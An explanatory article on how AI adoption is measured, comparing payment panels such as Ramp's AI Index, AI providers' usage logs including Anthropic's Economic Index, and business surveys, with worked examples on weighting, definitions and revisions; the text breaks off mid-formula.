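# Measuring how far organizations use and depend on AI: payment records, usage logs and surveys

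## What AI adoption figures count

AI adoption statistics estimate how many organizations use artificial intelligence or pay for it. Government agencies, financial companies and consultancies publish them, and in autumn 2026 their figures for businesses ranged from one in four to nearly nine in ten.

The lowest figure comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which questions a large sample of businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* keeps a running table of the results, which shows that 25.0% of US businesses were using AI in the two weeks to November 1. Ramp, which supplies companies with payment cards and bill-paying software, looks at purchases instead. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid for AI in October. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719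 people in 97 countries in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly use AI in at least one business function, according to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

Differences in timing do not explain the spread. The Census figure was 20.6% while McKinsey's survey was in the field, so comparing the same months widens the gap. The three figures could all be correct. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares the same three sources and warns against averaging them, because each covers a different population and measures a different activity.

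### An invoice line, a logged call, a ticked box

Evidence on business use of AI comes from payment records, AI providers' usage logs and surveys. In payment data, each observation is a line on a bill, such as "AI writing assistant, 12 seats, October, $300." Ramp uses lines like this, which prove that a company bought a product but not that anyone used it.

AI providers keep usage logs. Each time a customer's software sends a request to an AI model, the provider's computers record the time, the customer's account, the model and the amount of text that went in and came out. These entries are certain evidence of use, but each provider has them only for its own customers. Some of these records reach outsiders. For example, Ramp sells a product that imports usage and billing data from the AI providers its customers connect to it.

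In a survey, someone answers on behalf of a firm. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in any of its business functions in the last two weeks (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). A "yes" from a firm where one person tried a chatbot counts the same as a "yes" from a firm that runs its call center on AI.

Four billing terms recur throughout. A token is a unit of text, about as long as a short word, that providers use to measure and bill AI use. An API (application programming interface) lets a firm's own software call an AI model directly, and the provider bills this use by volume. A subscription is a fixed monthly or yearly fee, and a seat is one person's place on a subscription. A seat costs the same whether that person sends thousands of requests or none.

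An API bill depends on both use and price, and AI prices have been falling fast. In the week ending October 23, 2026, businesses in Ramp's token sample paid an average of $0.56 per million tokens from OpenAI or Anthropic. At that price, a request of 1,850 tokens with an answer of 420 tokens costs about an eighth of a cent. Compared with the week ending September 25, total token spending in the sample rose only 8.9%, while the number of tokens rose 37.1%.

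### Adoption, intensity and dependence

Adoption is whether an organization uses or pays for AI at all in a given period. Intensity is how much AI it uses, measured in money, tokens, hours or share of tasks. Dependence is how much it would still lose if the AI it uses became unavailable and it switched to whatever substitutes it had.

Adoption figures don't measure how much each firm uses AI. Among firms on Ramp that pay for AI, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October and the top 1% spent a median of $10,200, according to Kharazian. The second figure is more than 600 times the first, yet each firm counts once in the adoption figure. Surveys also find light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI and that the executives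 themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. The average British business that has adopted AI uses 1.6 AI tools, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026).

Ramp now focuses on the intensity of AI use. Its stated reason, in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, was that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%." Ramp's index rose 12.1 percentage points in the year to September 2026, and at that pace it would take about three and a half more years to reach 100%. The 600-to-one ratio is a better reason to focus on intensity.

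Intensity is an equally poor guide to dependence. A hypothetical insurance broker with 80 employees spends $2,000 a month on an AI writing assistant, at $25 per employee. It also runs a small program that sends all 6,000 claims emails it receives each month through an API to a model, which reads the policy number and forwards the message to the right desk. At 1,000 tokens per email and the October price, the sorting costs about $3.40 a month. In total, the broker spends about $25 per employee a month, somewhat above Ramp's median.

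Suppose the supplier of both services shuts down. The staff can write their own letters for a while, more slowly, or switch to another company's chatbot the same afternoon. But the broker no longer employs the clerks who used to sort the claims emails. Sorting them by hand, at three minutes each, would take 300 hours a month, so the broker would have to find and train two full-time people while claims pile up. Nearly all of the broker's dependence comes from less than 1% of its spending. Dropping the sorting program and rehiring the clerks would remove almost all of that dependence while hardly changing the broker's intensity.

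How much time a firm loses when an AI service becomes unavailable depends heavily on substitutability, meaning how easily and how fast the firm can replace the service with another supplier, older software or people. If the broker has already tested a second supplier's model on its claims emails, it loses half a day rather than several weeks. Invoices and usage logs don't show substitutability.

### Four questions to put to any figure

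To interpret an adoption figure, a reader needs to know whom it counts, how it weights them, what period it covers and what it treats as AI.

An AI adoption rate can differ by many points depending on who is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes the Census survey as covering US businesses outside farming that have employees and at least $1,000 in receipts, which excludes a consultant who works alone. Ramp counts more than 85,000 American businesses, all of them its customers. McKinsey counts people rather than firms, and 36% of its respondents work for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The size cut-off matters even within one official survey. In June 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) put AI use at 35% of businesses with ten or more employees and 28% of businesses with fewer than ten, so a headline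 that gives 35% as the rate for "UK businesses" leaves out the smallest ones.

Weighting is less visible and can matter more. A firm-weighted rate counts each firm once. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm by its number of employees. If $a_i$ is 1 when firm $i$ uses AI and 0 when it does not, $e_i$ is the number of people it employs, and there are $N$ firms, then

$$\text{firm-weighted rate} = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{N}, \qquad \text{employment-weighted rate} = \frac{\sum_i e_i a_i}{\sum_i e_i}.$$

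In a hypothetical group of ten firms, two use AI, one with 190 employees and one with 10. The other eight have 15 employees each and do not use it. The firm-weighted adoption rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The two adopters employ 200 of the 320 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 62.5%. The share of workers who use AI themselves is a separate figure. If only 48 of the adopters' 200 employees do, that share is 48 out of 320, or 15%.

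The US economy resembles the ten firms. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of workers, according to Allen's Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Large firms are also more likely to use AI. Across the six Census surveys to October 4, 2026, Willison found average use of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% among firms with five to nine. Weighting by employment therefore raises the adoption rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment.

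Period means both the date of a figure and the length of time it covers. The Census window is two weeks and Ramp's is a calendar month, while McKinsey's respondents decide for themselves what "regular" use is. In its research on small businesses, JPMorganChase uses the widest possible window for adopters, counting any firm that has ever paid for an AI service. It calls a firm a user if it paid during the period in question. A shop that bought one month of a chatbot in 2023 and then canceled is still an adopter, so the adopter rate within a fixed group of firms can never fall. The date matters because adoption rates can change quickly. The Census rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, so if one source's figure is from last winter and another's is from this autumn, they will differ partly because of the time between them.

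What a figure counts as AI is the hardest of the four to determine. Allen reports results from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions executives. In November 2025, weighted by employment, 78% of firms used AI of some sort and 54% used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The same executives answered both questions in the same month, and the narrower definition lowered the figure by 24 points. Figures also depend on which uses of AI they include. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services." According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), that wording was not meant to include simple tasks like drafting emails.

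Payment data count a business as an AI adopter only if it pays for AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) announced that the bank's public database now includes 14 of Ramp's series, and cautioned that they miss free tools, AI features inside other software and the intensity of use. An accounting firm whose staff use a free chatbot all day is a non-adopter in Ramp's index, but it is an adopter in the Census survey if the person who fills in the form knows about the chatbot use.

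The table below gives the answers for five published figures. The last two come from Allen's comparison, and the Real-Time Population Survey, in the bottom row, is a survey of individuals.

| Source | Figure | Population | Weighting | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, from Kent Applied | 25.0% | US nonfarm businesses with employees | Each firm once | Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | AI in any business function |
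| Ramp AI Index, from Kharazian | 56.8% | US businesses on Ramp | Each firm once | October 2026 | Any payment for an AI product or service |
| McKinsey, from Tinkoff and colleagues | 89% | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | By country's share of world GDP | May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, from Allen | 78% | Executives at US firms | By employment | November 2025 | AI of any sort |
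| Real-Time Population Survey, from Allen | 41% | US workers | Each worker once | November 2025 | Generative AI at work |

### Who needs which measure

Statistical agencies have to describe the whole economy and how it changes, so they need a representative sample and a question that stays the same for years. They can accept a crude yes or no answer. Highfill and Samuels of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, used the Census survey in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* to compare the share of businesses that expected to use AI with the share that used it six months later. On average, the forecasts came within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the bureau's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, although accuracy varied greatly by industry. A sample of one company's customers, which changes as the company wins new business, could not support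 that test for the whole economy.

Central banks care about jobs, productivity and whether AI investment is sustainable, which Allen names among the pressing questions behind his note. For jobs, the number of firms using AI matters little, because 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees and together they employ about a quarter of the workforce. Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that have adopted AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI on the job. He treats the executives' 78% figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work. Workers with access don't necessarily use the tools regularly. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

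Adoption figures are nearly useless to investors who want to estimate an AI company's revenue. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Ten thousand new small customers paying the median rate would raise the adoption figure but add little revenue, whereas a spending cut at a few dozen software firms would noticeably reduce revenue and leave adoption almost unchanged. Investors need data on spending per firm, and separate data on token volumes and prices.

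People who assess risks from AI need to measure how much organizations depend on it. They want to know what happens to a hospital or a payments processor when a model fails, when its supplier withdraws it, or when someone discovers a fault serious enough that the organization ought to switch it off. An organization that cannot work without the model will be slow to do so. None of the figures in the table measures this dependence. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, from the UK government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026), comes nearer. It is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses and covers frequency of use, spending and the importance of AI tools as separate topics, but importance is still the respondent's opinion. A manager at the invented broker would probably think first of the writing assistants, which all 80 employees use, and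 might not mention the program that sorts the claims.

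## Reading card and invoice records

A manager at the invented insurance broker might forget the program that sorts claims emails, but the broker still pays for it every month. A financial company that processes those payments can see the supplier, amount and date without asking anyone, but it has to work out which payments were for AI. A payment panel is the set of firms whose card, invoice and bank payments such a company can see. The best-known panel for AI belongs to Ramp, which uses it to calculate the monthly Ramp AI Index.

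### From a receipt to an adoption rate

Ramp's customers pay by card or through its bill-paying service. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) found that 66% of all spending in Ramp's data was by bank transfer, so an index built on card records alone would miss most of it.

The index starts with the text of receipts and bills. Customers upload these after a purchase, and Ramp's software extracts the wording of each line. A card statement might show only that a firm paid Google $312, while the receipt shows whether the money bought advertising, email accounts or an AI subscription.

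Ramp next identifies the merchant. Card networks assign each merchant a category code, but the codes alone don't identify merchants consistently, according to Stevens. Ramp therefore keeps its own merchant database, which draws on information from payment processors and customers, and matches each payment to it where possible.

The third step is to decide from the merchant's name and the line items whether the purchase was AI. The classification in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) is meant to capture large language models, rented AI chips, services that run models for customers, coding agents, API tokens, image and video generators, and AI search and research software. If the merchant sells only AI, its name is enough. For companies like Google and Microsoft, which also sell other products, the line item has to show whether the purchase was AI. Stevens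 left Google, Microsoft and Meta out of his own study because he had difficulty isolating spending on their AI products.

Ramp then applies a simple rule: a business that makes at least one positive payment for AI in a month is an adopter that month. If $p_{it}$ is the AI spending that Ramp identifies for firm $i$ in month $t$, and the panel has $N_t$ firms, then

$$\text{adoption rate}_t = \frac{\text{number of firms with } p_{it} > 0}{N_t}.$$

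The broker's $3.40 bill for sorting emails would be enough. In their study of jobs, Kharazian and his co-authors required more, at least $100 in each of three consecutive months, to exclude one-off experiments by employees. The $2,000 writing assistants would meet that threshold, but the sorting program never would. A dollar threshold therefore excludes cheap uses that a firm cannot do without, as well as casual ones.

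The monthly rule counts a firm on an annual plan only in the month it pays. Suppose that, of 100 firms, 40 pay for AI every month and another 12 pay once a year, one in each calendar month. The rule gives an adoption rate of 41%, although 52 firms have a subscription. Ramp does not mention any adjustment for this in its published method. Irregular payment is common, at least among small firms. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) reports that only 30% of those paying for generative AI in 2025 made 12 or more payments that year, though some of the rest will have started partway through it.

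Finally, Ramp sorts firms by sector and size. Its models predict each firm's industry and assign a size class from data on revenue and employee numbers, rather than relying on what firms say about themselves. Small means 1 to 24 employees, medium 25 to 99, and large 100 or more. If a model predicts the wrong industry, the overall rate doesn't change, but the firm counts towards the wrong sector's rate. Outdated employee counts also distort spending per employee. If Ramp's data still list 10 employees at a start-up that has grown to 40, its spending per employee will look four times its true level.

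Ramp's token volumes and prices come from a separate sample of customers. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian and Stevens, 2026) uses token data to show that business use falls sharply at weekends.

### The latest results

The index reached 56.8% in October 2026, up from 55.9% in September. Ramp's September figures show how much the rate varies across the panel.

| Group of businesses on Ramp | Share paying for AI, September 2026 |
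|---|---|
| Information | 79.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% |
| Manufacturing | 60.9% |
| Retail trade | 49.9% |
| Construction | 43.2% |
| Healthcare | 42.5% |
| Accommodation and food | 33.0% |
| Large businesses | 65.7% |
| Medium-sized businesses | 62.5% |
| Small businesses | 50.0% |

Rates differ by 47 points across sectors but by only 16 across size classes. The mix of industries among Ramp's customers therefore strongly affects the overall rate, even if Ramp measures each industry perfectly.

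Large firms are the most likely to pay for AI, yet they spend the least per employee. Among paying firms, the median was $3 per employee a month at large businesses and $23 at small ones, according to TechInformed's account of Ramp's summer data. Firms with venture capital spent a median of $76, against $7 for firms owned by private equity funds. Ramp's payment data can't show whether large companies are buying AI for only a few of their staff or paying for their biggest contracts outside Ramp, and either may be the case.

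Rates for individual suppliers overlap because a firm can pay several. Kharazian reports that in October, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both suppliers. That is at least half of the firms that paid for AI. These firms may use each supplier for different work, so they can't necessarily switch from one to the other.

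Ramp calculates spending per employee by dividing each paying firm's AI bill by its headcount. In October, the median was $16.32 for all paying firms, $801 for the top 10% and $10,200 for the top 1%. Ranking firms this way favors small companies with large bills. A five-person start-up that spends $51,000 a month is typical of the top 1%, while a bank with 50,000 employees and a monthly bill of $5 million spends $100 per employee, well below the top 10%'s median.

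A median can also fall while established customers spend more. JPMorganChase found that small businesses that first paid for AI in 2019 spent a median of about $50 a month at the start and $90 by 2025. For those that started in 2024, the median rose from $20 to $29. But the median across all paying firms fell from about $80 in 2022 to $30 in 2025, because so many newcomers had bought cheap subscriptions.

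Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. If so, the average firm in that 1% pays about 400 times as much as the average firm in the other 99%. He describes the top firms as highly correlated because they are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A funding squeeze could make many of them cut spending at once.

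The 80% figure is an extrapolation, because Ramp sees only its own customers' payments. Separate evidence also suggests that there are a few very large buyers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* cites a report that two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue when it reached $5 billion in 2025. The makers of both tools resell AI to other firms, so a few buyers can represent many users, and a failure of Anthropic's models could affect software teams whose employers have never paid Anthropic.

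Ramp has also begun to divide spending by department. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify, and customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Because so much of the spending comes from so few firms, a handful of large customers could produce that increase, so it is weak evidence that support teams in general have adopted AI.

### Figures that changed after publication

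In May 2026, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among businesses, with April adoption at 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. In Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company's large deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card." The objection misdescribed the index, which also includes invoices and bank transfers, but Ramp had been missing many of OpenAI's customers.

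In June, Ramp changed its method "to better capture enterprise spend on OpenAI and Anthropic," and explained little else about the change. Under the new method, the May rates were 39.5% for OpenAI, down 0.1 points from April, and 41% for Anthropic, up 2.5 points. The April rates under the same method were therefore about 39.6% and 38.5%.

| Supplier | April, as first published | April, implied by the new method | Difference | May, new method |
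|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32.3% | 39.6% | +7.3 points | 39.5% |
| Anthropic | 34.4% | 38.5% | +4.1 points | 41.0% |

Only a comparison of the two April columns shows the effect of the change in method. Comparing the old April figure with the new May figure would suggest that OpenAI gained seven points in a month, when its share barely moved. The May announcement also no longer holds under the new method, because OpenAI was still ahead by 1.1 points in April and Anthropic passed it a month later.

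If the new method is right and the panel stayed the same, the old method missed at least 18% of the businesses that paid OpenAI and at least 11% of those that paid Anthropic. The true shares could be higher, because any firms that the old method wrongly credited to a supplier would offset some of the misses. But new customers could account for part of the difference between the old and new figures, since Ramp described its panel as over 50,000 companies in its spring report and more than 70,000 in June.

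The overall adoption rate seems much more reliable than the supplier shares. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reported 44.8% for October 2025, up 0.9 points from September, which puts September at 43.9%. Ramp's current figures imply 43.8% for September. This suggests that the old method already counted most of these firms as AI buyers and mainly missed which suppliers they were paying. The evidence is weak, because it covers only one month, well before the change. Still, supplier shares clearly need a margin of error of several points. The correction also matters for the ranking, because it favored OpenAI by 3.2 points, not much less than Anthropic's 4.2-point lead in October.

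Late bills are another source of revisions. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending per employee in the top 1% had fallen 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Fortune (2026) repeated that the biggest spenders had cut back by nearly 10%. Ramp had already raised the July figure from about $7,400 after more transactions arrived, and it warned that the new results could change too. Its August figure is now $8,568, which is 19% higher than the first estimate and above the $7,976 reported for July. The July figure may have been raised again as well, so the revision doesn't prove that spending rose in August, but it does make the reported cut unreliable.

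Revisions can also lower an estimate. Ramp's dashboard gave the September median as $15.70 per employee, while Kharazian's November post implies $15.39. The October figure of $10,200 for the top 1% is a first estimate, published on November 11, and could change by hundreds of dollars.

### Other payment panels

JPMorganChase has the largest published panel of small firms. It covers 4.6 million firms that held Chase business accounts at some point between 2019 and 2025. Its researchers compiled a list of AI providers and identified more than 500 AI tools in use. A provider qualifies if AI is a core part of its product or if it has made substantial, identifiable investments in AI. Any payment to a listed provider counts as an AI payment. The payment records have no line items, so the researchers cannot separate payments for a provider's AI products from payments for anything else it sells.

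By December 2025, 17.7% of these small firms had paid for AI at least once. The researchers note that the Census survey gave 17.8% for the same period, but the match is largely a coincidence. The Census Bureau asks only firms with employees, and only about the last two weeks. JPMorganChase also includes people who work alone, which lowers its rate, and firms that have stopped paying, which raises it. Among its firms with employees, the rate was 26.1%.

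The bank also publishes a monthly measure. According to Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026), about 16% of its small-business customers with any card spending paid for AI with a Chase business credit card in July. Chase identifies these payments by searching each card transaction's description for AI merchants and checking the amount. The measure covers only customers with at least two years of account history, so it excludes the newest firms, which adopt AI fastest. In JPMorganChase's data, a tenth of firms founded in 2025 had paid for AI within about six months, while firms founded in 2019 took 77 months to reach that share.

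| Panel | Firms | Payments | How it identifies AI | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, small businesses | Ramp customers with 1–24 employees | Cards, invoices, bank transfers | Merchant name and line items | Paid in the month | 50.0%, September 2026 |
| JPMorganChase | Small firms with Chase business accounts | Payments from Chase business customers | List of AI providers | Ever paid | 17.7%, December 2025 |
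| Chase | Small firms with card spending and two years' history | Chase business credit cards | Transaction description and amount | Paid in the month | About 16%, July 2026 |

Ramp and Chase both count small firms that paid for AI in a single month, but Ramp's rate is three times Chase's. Two months' growth cannot explain the difference, and neither rate comes from a survey. Much of the gap must come from who the customers are and which payments each company sees, so using payment data does little by itself to guarantee a reliable rate.

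Some panels don't produce an adoption rate. Bank of America Institute (2026) tracks the yearly growth in payments per small-business client to "tech services (including AI)," so a rise could come from accounting software rather than AI.

### What payments miss or misread

Free tools and personal accounts don't appear in a company's payment records. In July, Chase asked about 700 small-business owners whether they used AI in their business, and 83% said yes, compared with the 16% who paid by card. Free use accounts for only part of that gap, because the survey also counted AI features inside other software and included some owners who were not Chase customers.

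AI bundled with office software is even harder to detect, because the firm pays for it but the bill doesn't mention AI. Ramp says it is probably undercounting businesses that use Google's Gemini through their Google Workspace plans. Ramp's *Business spend signals* found that 14% of traditional online software vendors billed for an AI feature in the past year, up from 8% a year earlier. The other 86% either had no such feature or included it in the price. If a vendor starts listing its AI assistant separately on invoices, a payment panel could record thousands of new adopters even though nobody has changed how they work.

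Many firms buy models through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, which adds the charge to the bill for storage and computing. Ramp's line-item data capture some of these purchases, including API credits billed through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes an interview with Ramp's economist. Ramp can't identify the purchase if the invoice lists only "cloud services, October."

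When a firm buys AI through a reseller, the panel may correctly record the purchase but not show whose model the firm uses. A company that pays Cursor may be running Anthropic's models, but the record shows only Cursor. Ramp has the same difficulty when it estimates the use of open-source models, which anyone can download and run. It counts customers of routing platforms, which pass requests to many models, and by that measure 3.6% of businesses used open-source models. Ramp notes that the true share is probably lower, because these platforms also sell access to closed models.

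Unused seats, by contrast, can make payment data overstate use. A firm that bought 200 seats last year and uses 30 of them looks the same in the data as a firm that uses all 200. The adoption rate is wrong only if nobody at the firm uses any seats, but spending per employee overstates use whenever seats go unused.

Contracts outside the panel are probably the most serious gap for large organizations. A company with 20,000 employees might use Ramp cards for travel and small purchases while its purchasing department pays for a $3 million AI contract through another system. If one employee puts a $20 chatbot subscription on a Ramp card, the company counts as an adopter with $20 of recorded AI spending.

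Even a complete record of payments to AI vendors would leave out much of what AI costs. When the Atlanta Fed (2026) surveyed firms about AI spending, it told them to include hardware, worker training and support from IT staff. A hospital that runs an open-source model on its own servers might pay no AI company, so it could depend heavily on AI and still appear in a payment panel as a non-adopter. JPMorganChase likewise says that its data do not capture tools that firms build for themselves.

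### Ramp's case for payments over surveys

When Ramp launched the index, it argued that the US government was "vastly underreporting AI adoption." Ramp (2025) called the Census Bureau's old question, about using AI to produce goods and services, broad and abstract. Ramp said respondents had to draw an arbitrary line when deciding whether, for example, sales chatbots or software engineers who code with AI counted. With payment records, firms don't have to decide what counts as using AI.

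The Census Bureau's interviews supported Ramp's complaint about the wording of the bureau's question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's finding that some respondents first answered no but later in the interview described using AI for hiring or accounting. After the bureau changed the question to cover any business function, its rate nearly doubled to 18%. Ramp's figure for December 2025 was 46.6%, so a gap of nearly 29 points remained even with the better wording.

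One likely reason, which Ramp acknowledges in its *Business Spending Report* (2026), is that its customers "tend to be more tech-forward than typical U.S. businesses" and so are more likely to adopt AI. Kharazian and colleagues also describe the firms in their jobs study as a selected group, not a nationally representative one. Ramp usually replies that its data also miss free tools and personal accounts, so actual adoption may be even higher. That is a good argument about Ramp's customers, but it has little bearing on other businesses, and Ramp's headlines often refer simply to "U.S. businesses."

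Ramp also has a commercial interest, because it sells software for managing AI spending. The same spending report calls AI "the fastest-growing, most under-managed spend category" and warns that billing by the token has created a blind spot for finance teams. Ramp's economists don't simply talk up the market, and Kharazian spent much of the autumn arguing that growth in AI spending was faltering. But unpredictable bills still give companies a reason to buy cost-control software. A more practical concern is that outsiders cannot check the classification, because the transactions are private. The St. Louis Fed republishes the series, but Ramp still calculates them.

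### A procedure for reading a payment index

1. Find the denominator. It might be all of a company's customers, only those with card spending, or only those with two years of history.
2. List the payment channels. If the panel has only cards, expect it to miss large contracts.
3. Check how the publisher identifies AI. Line items can separate an AI subscription from other products by the same seller, and a list of merchants cannot.
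4. Look for the time rule and any minimum payment. "Paid this month," "paid $100 for three months running" and "ever paid" give different rates for the same firms.
5. For spending figures, check whether non-payers are included, and whether a median has moved because new firms joined.
6. Compare two months only if both figures come from the same release and the same method. Treat the newest figure for a small group, such as the top 1%, as provisional for at least two months.
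7. Before accepting a rise as new use, ask whether a change in billing could have produced it. Vendors may have started to itemize AI, or customers may have moved from annual to monthly plans.
8. Rewrite the headline with its limits included. "More than half of US businesses use AI" becomes "56.8% of businesses on Ramp made at least one payment in October 2026 that Ramp identified as AI."

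## Reading providers' usage logs and token counts

A payment record shows that a firm bought AI from a provider. The provider's logs also contain the text the firm sent and the text the model returned, so they can show what kind of work the firm gives to AI. They show much less about what happens to that work afterwards.

### What a provider can see of an API call

The hypothetical insurance broker sends 6,000 claims emails a month through an API. For each one, the provider can see the instruction to find a policy number, the email and the number the model returned. It can guess from this text that the broker is sorting mail, but it cannot tell whether the email reached the right desk, whether a clerk checked it first, or whether anyone at the broker could still sort the mail by hand.

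The provider also can't see the customer's own users. If a software company did the sorting for 500 brokers through its own API account, the provider would see one customer with heavy usage.

API logs can fail to show which requests belong to the same job. Anthropic (2026) explains in *Economic primitives*, the January edition of its Economic Index, that API requests arrive with nothing to link them to earlier exchanges. Each API record therefore contains one request and its answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, while a conversation on Claude.ai, the company's chat website, is kept whole.

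### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people and businesses do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. For the January edition, Anthropic randomly sampled one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API records from a single week in November 2025. Because Anthropic sampled records, each customer counts in proportion to its traffic. A coding tool that sends 14 million requests a week counts 10,000 times as much as the broker, which sends about 1,400. The percentages therefore describe traffic and can't be converted into shares of firms.

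Claude, not Anthropic's staff, reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed list of questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. Software then groups similar answers and drops any group too small to protect privacy.

Claude also matches each record to a task in O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks of each occupation, such as "modifying software to correct errors." The match identifies the task but not the user's job. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data for its June edition, managers made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

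Finally, Claude assigns each record to one of five types of interaction, which Anthropic groups into automation and augmentation.

| Type | What happens | Group | Example at the broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | Automation | "Find the policy number in this email" |
| Feedback loop | The user automates a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation | "That failed on PDFs, try again" |
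| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine the work together | Augmentation | Redrafting a letter several times |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation | "What does this exclusion mean?" |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation | "Did I miss anything in this quote?" |

A task can count as "automation" here even if someone is watching or the model makes few decisions. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. The measure suits chat better than API traffic, because a long exchange that reaches the provider as separate requests could look like one-off commands.

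### What the 2026 editions found about API use

Anthropic first published API results in September 2025, when 77% of business uses were automation. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) came out in March, after the January edition, and another edition followed in June.

| Edition | Data from | Top ten tasks' share of API records | Automated share of API records | Changes in products or methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
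| September 2025 | August 2025 | 28% | 77% | First API data |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 32% | About 75% | A newer Claude model does the classifying |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | 33% | "Decreased sharply," with no figure in the main text | Much more traffic from Claude Code, a coding agent |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Continuous sampling, monthly data, new classifier for outputs |

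In the January edition, Anthropic interpreted the rise from 28% to 32% as a sign that a few high-value uses were growing faster than others. That may be right, but the company had also replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the model that classifies the records. It says such changes usually have modest effects, and a four-point rise is small enough that the new model could account for it.

The next figure, 33%, shows that concentration stayed roughly flat, probably because two changes offset each other. Coding grew as a share of API traffic, which would normally raise concentration because fixing software errors is already the most common task. But Claude Code splits a programming job into many small calls, which the classifier labels as different tasks. A bug fix that once counted as a single task might now count as reading a file, writing a test and editing a function. Anthropic gives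 this splitting as the reason for the flat figure.

The fall in automation is harder to interpret. The March edition reports a sharp fall in the API data, but its introduction says that augmentation rose only slightly. Some records fit neither group, and the three shares must add up to 100%, so if automation fell by, say, 15 points and augmentation rose by 2, the unclassified share must have grown by 13. The trade publication PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic doesn't say so in its main text, but the arithmetic supports that explanation, and fragments of Claude Code sessions are the obvious candidates for the unclassified records. The fall is therefore poor evidence that businesses have put people back in charge of automated work. In the same edition, Anthropic found that the shares of two kinds of API workflow, sales outreach and automated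 trading, had at least doubled in three months.

The November data describe API use most fully. About 74% of API records were for work, compared with 46% of Claude.ai conversations, and 64% were directive, compared with 32% of conversations. Office and administrative tasks had risen by three percentage points to 13% of API records. Sorting emails into predefined labels, which is close to what the broker's program does, made up 0.23%. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 49% of API records and 67% of conversations. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can clarify and correct. Claude may also underrate its success in API records, because a request from the middle of a job looks unfinished when Claude sees it alone.

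A change between two editions of a usage report may not be a trend. On Claude.ai, the share of directive conversations rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, which suggested that users were quickly learning to delegate, but it fell back to 32% by November.

### Errors and omissions in one provider's data

The Index covers only Anthropic's customers and leaves out traffic that reaches Anthropic's models through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Large companies often buy through a cloud supplier, so the API sample may over-represent software start-ups and individual developers.

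The classifiers also make mistakes. To check the ones it introduced in January, Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a researcher's on a small set of chats whose users had given feedback, which allowed staff to read them. For API traffic it used internal and synthetic data. It claims only that the measures point in the right direction. That is enough to show that API use is more automated than chat, but a change of a few points between editions is another matter. If the true automated share is $p$ and the classifier mislabels a fraction $e$ of each group, the measured share is

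$$m = p(1-e) + (1-p)e.$$

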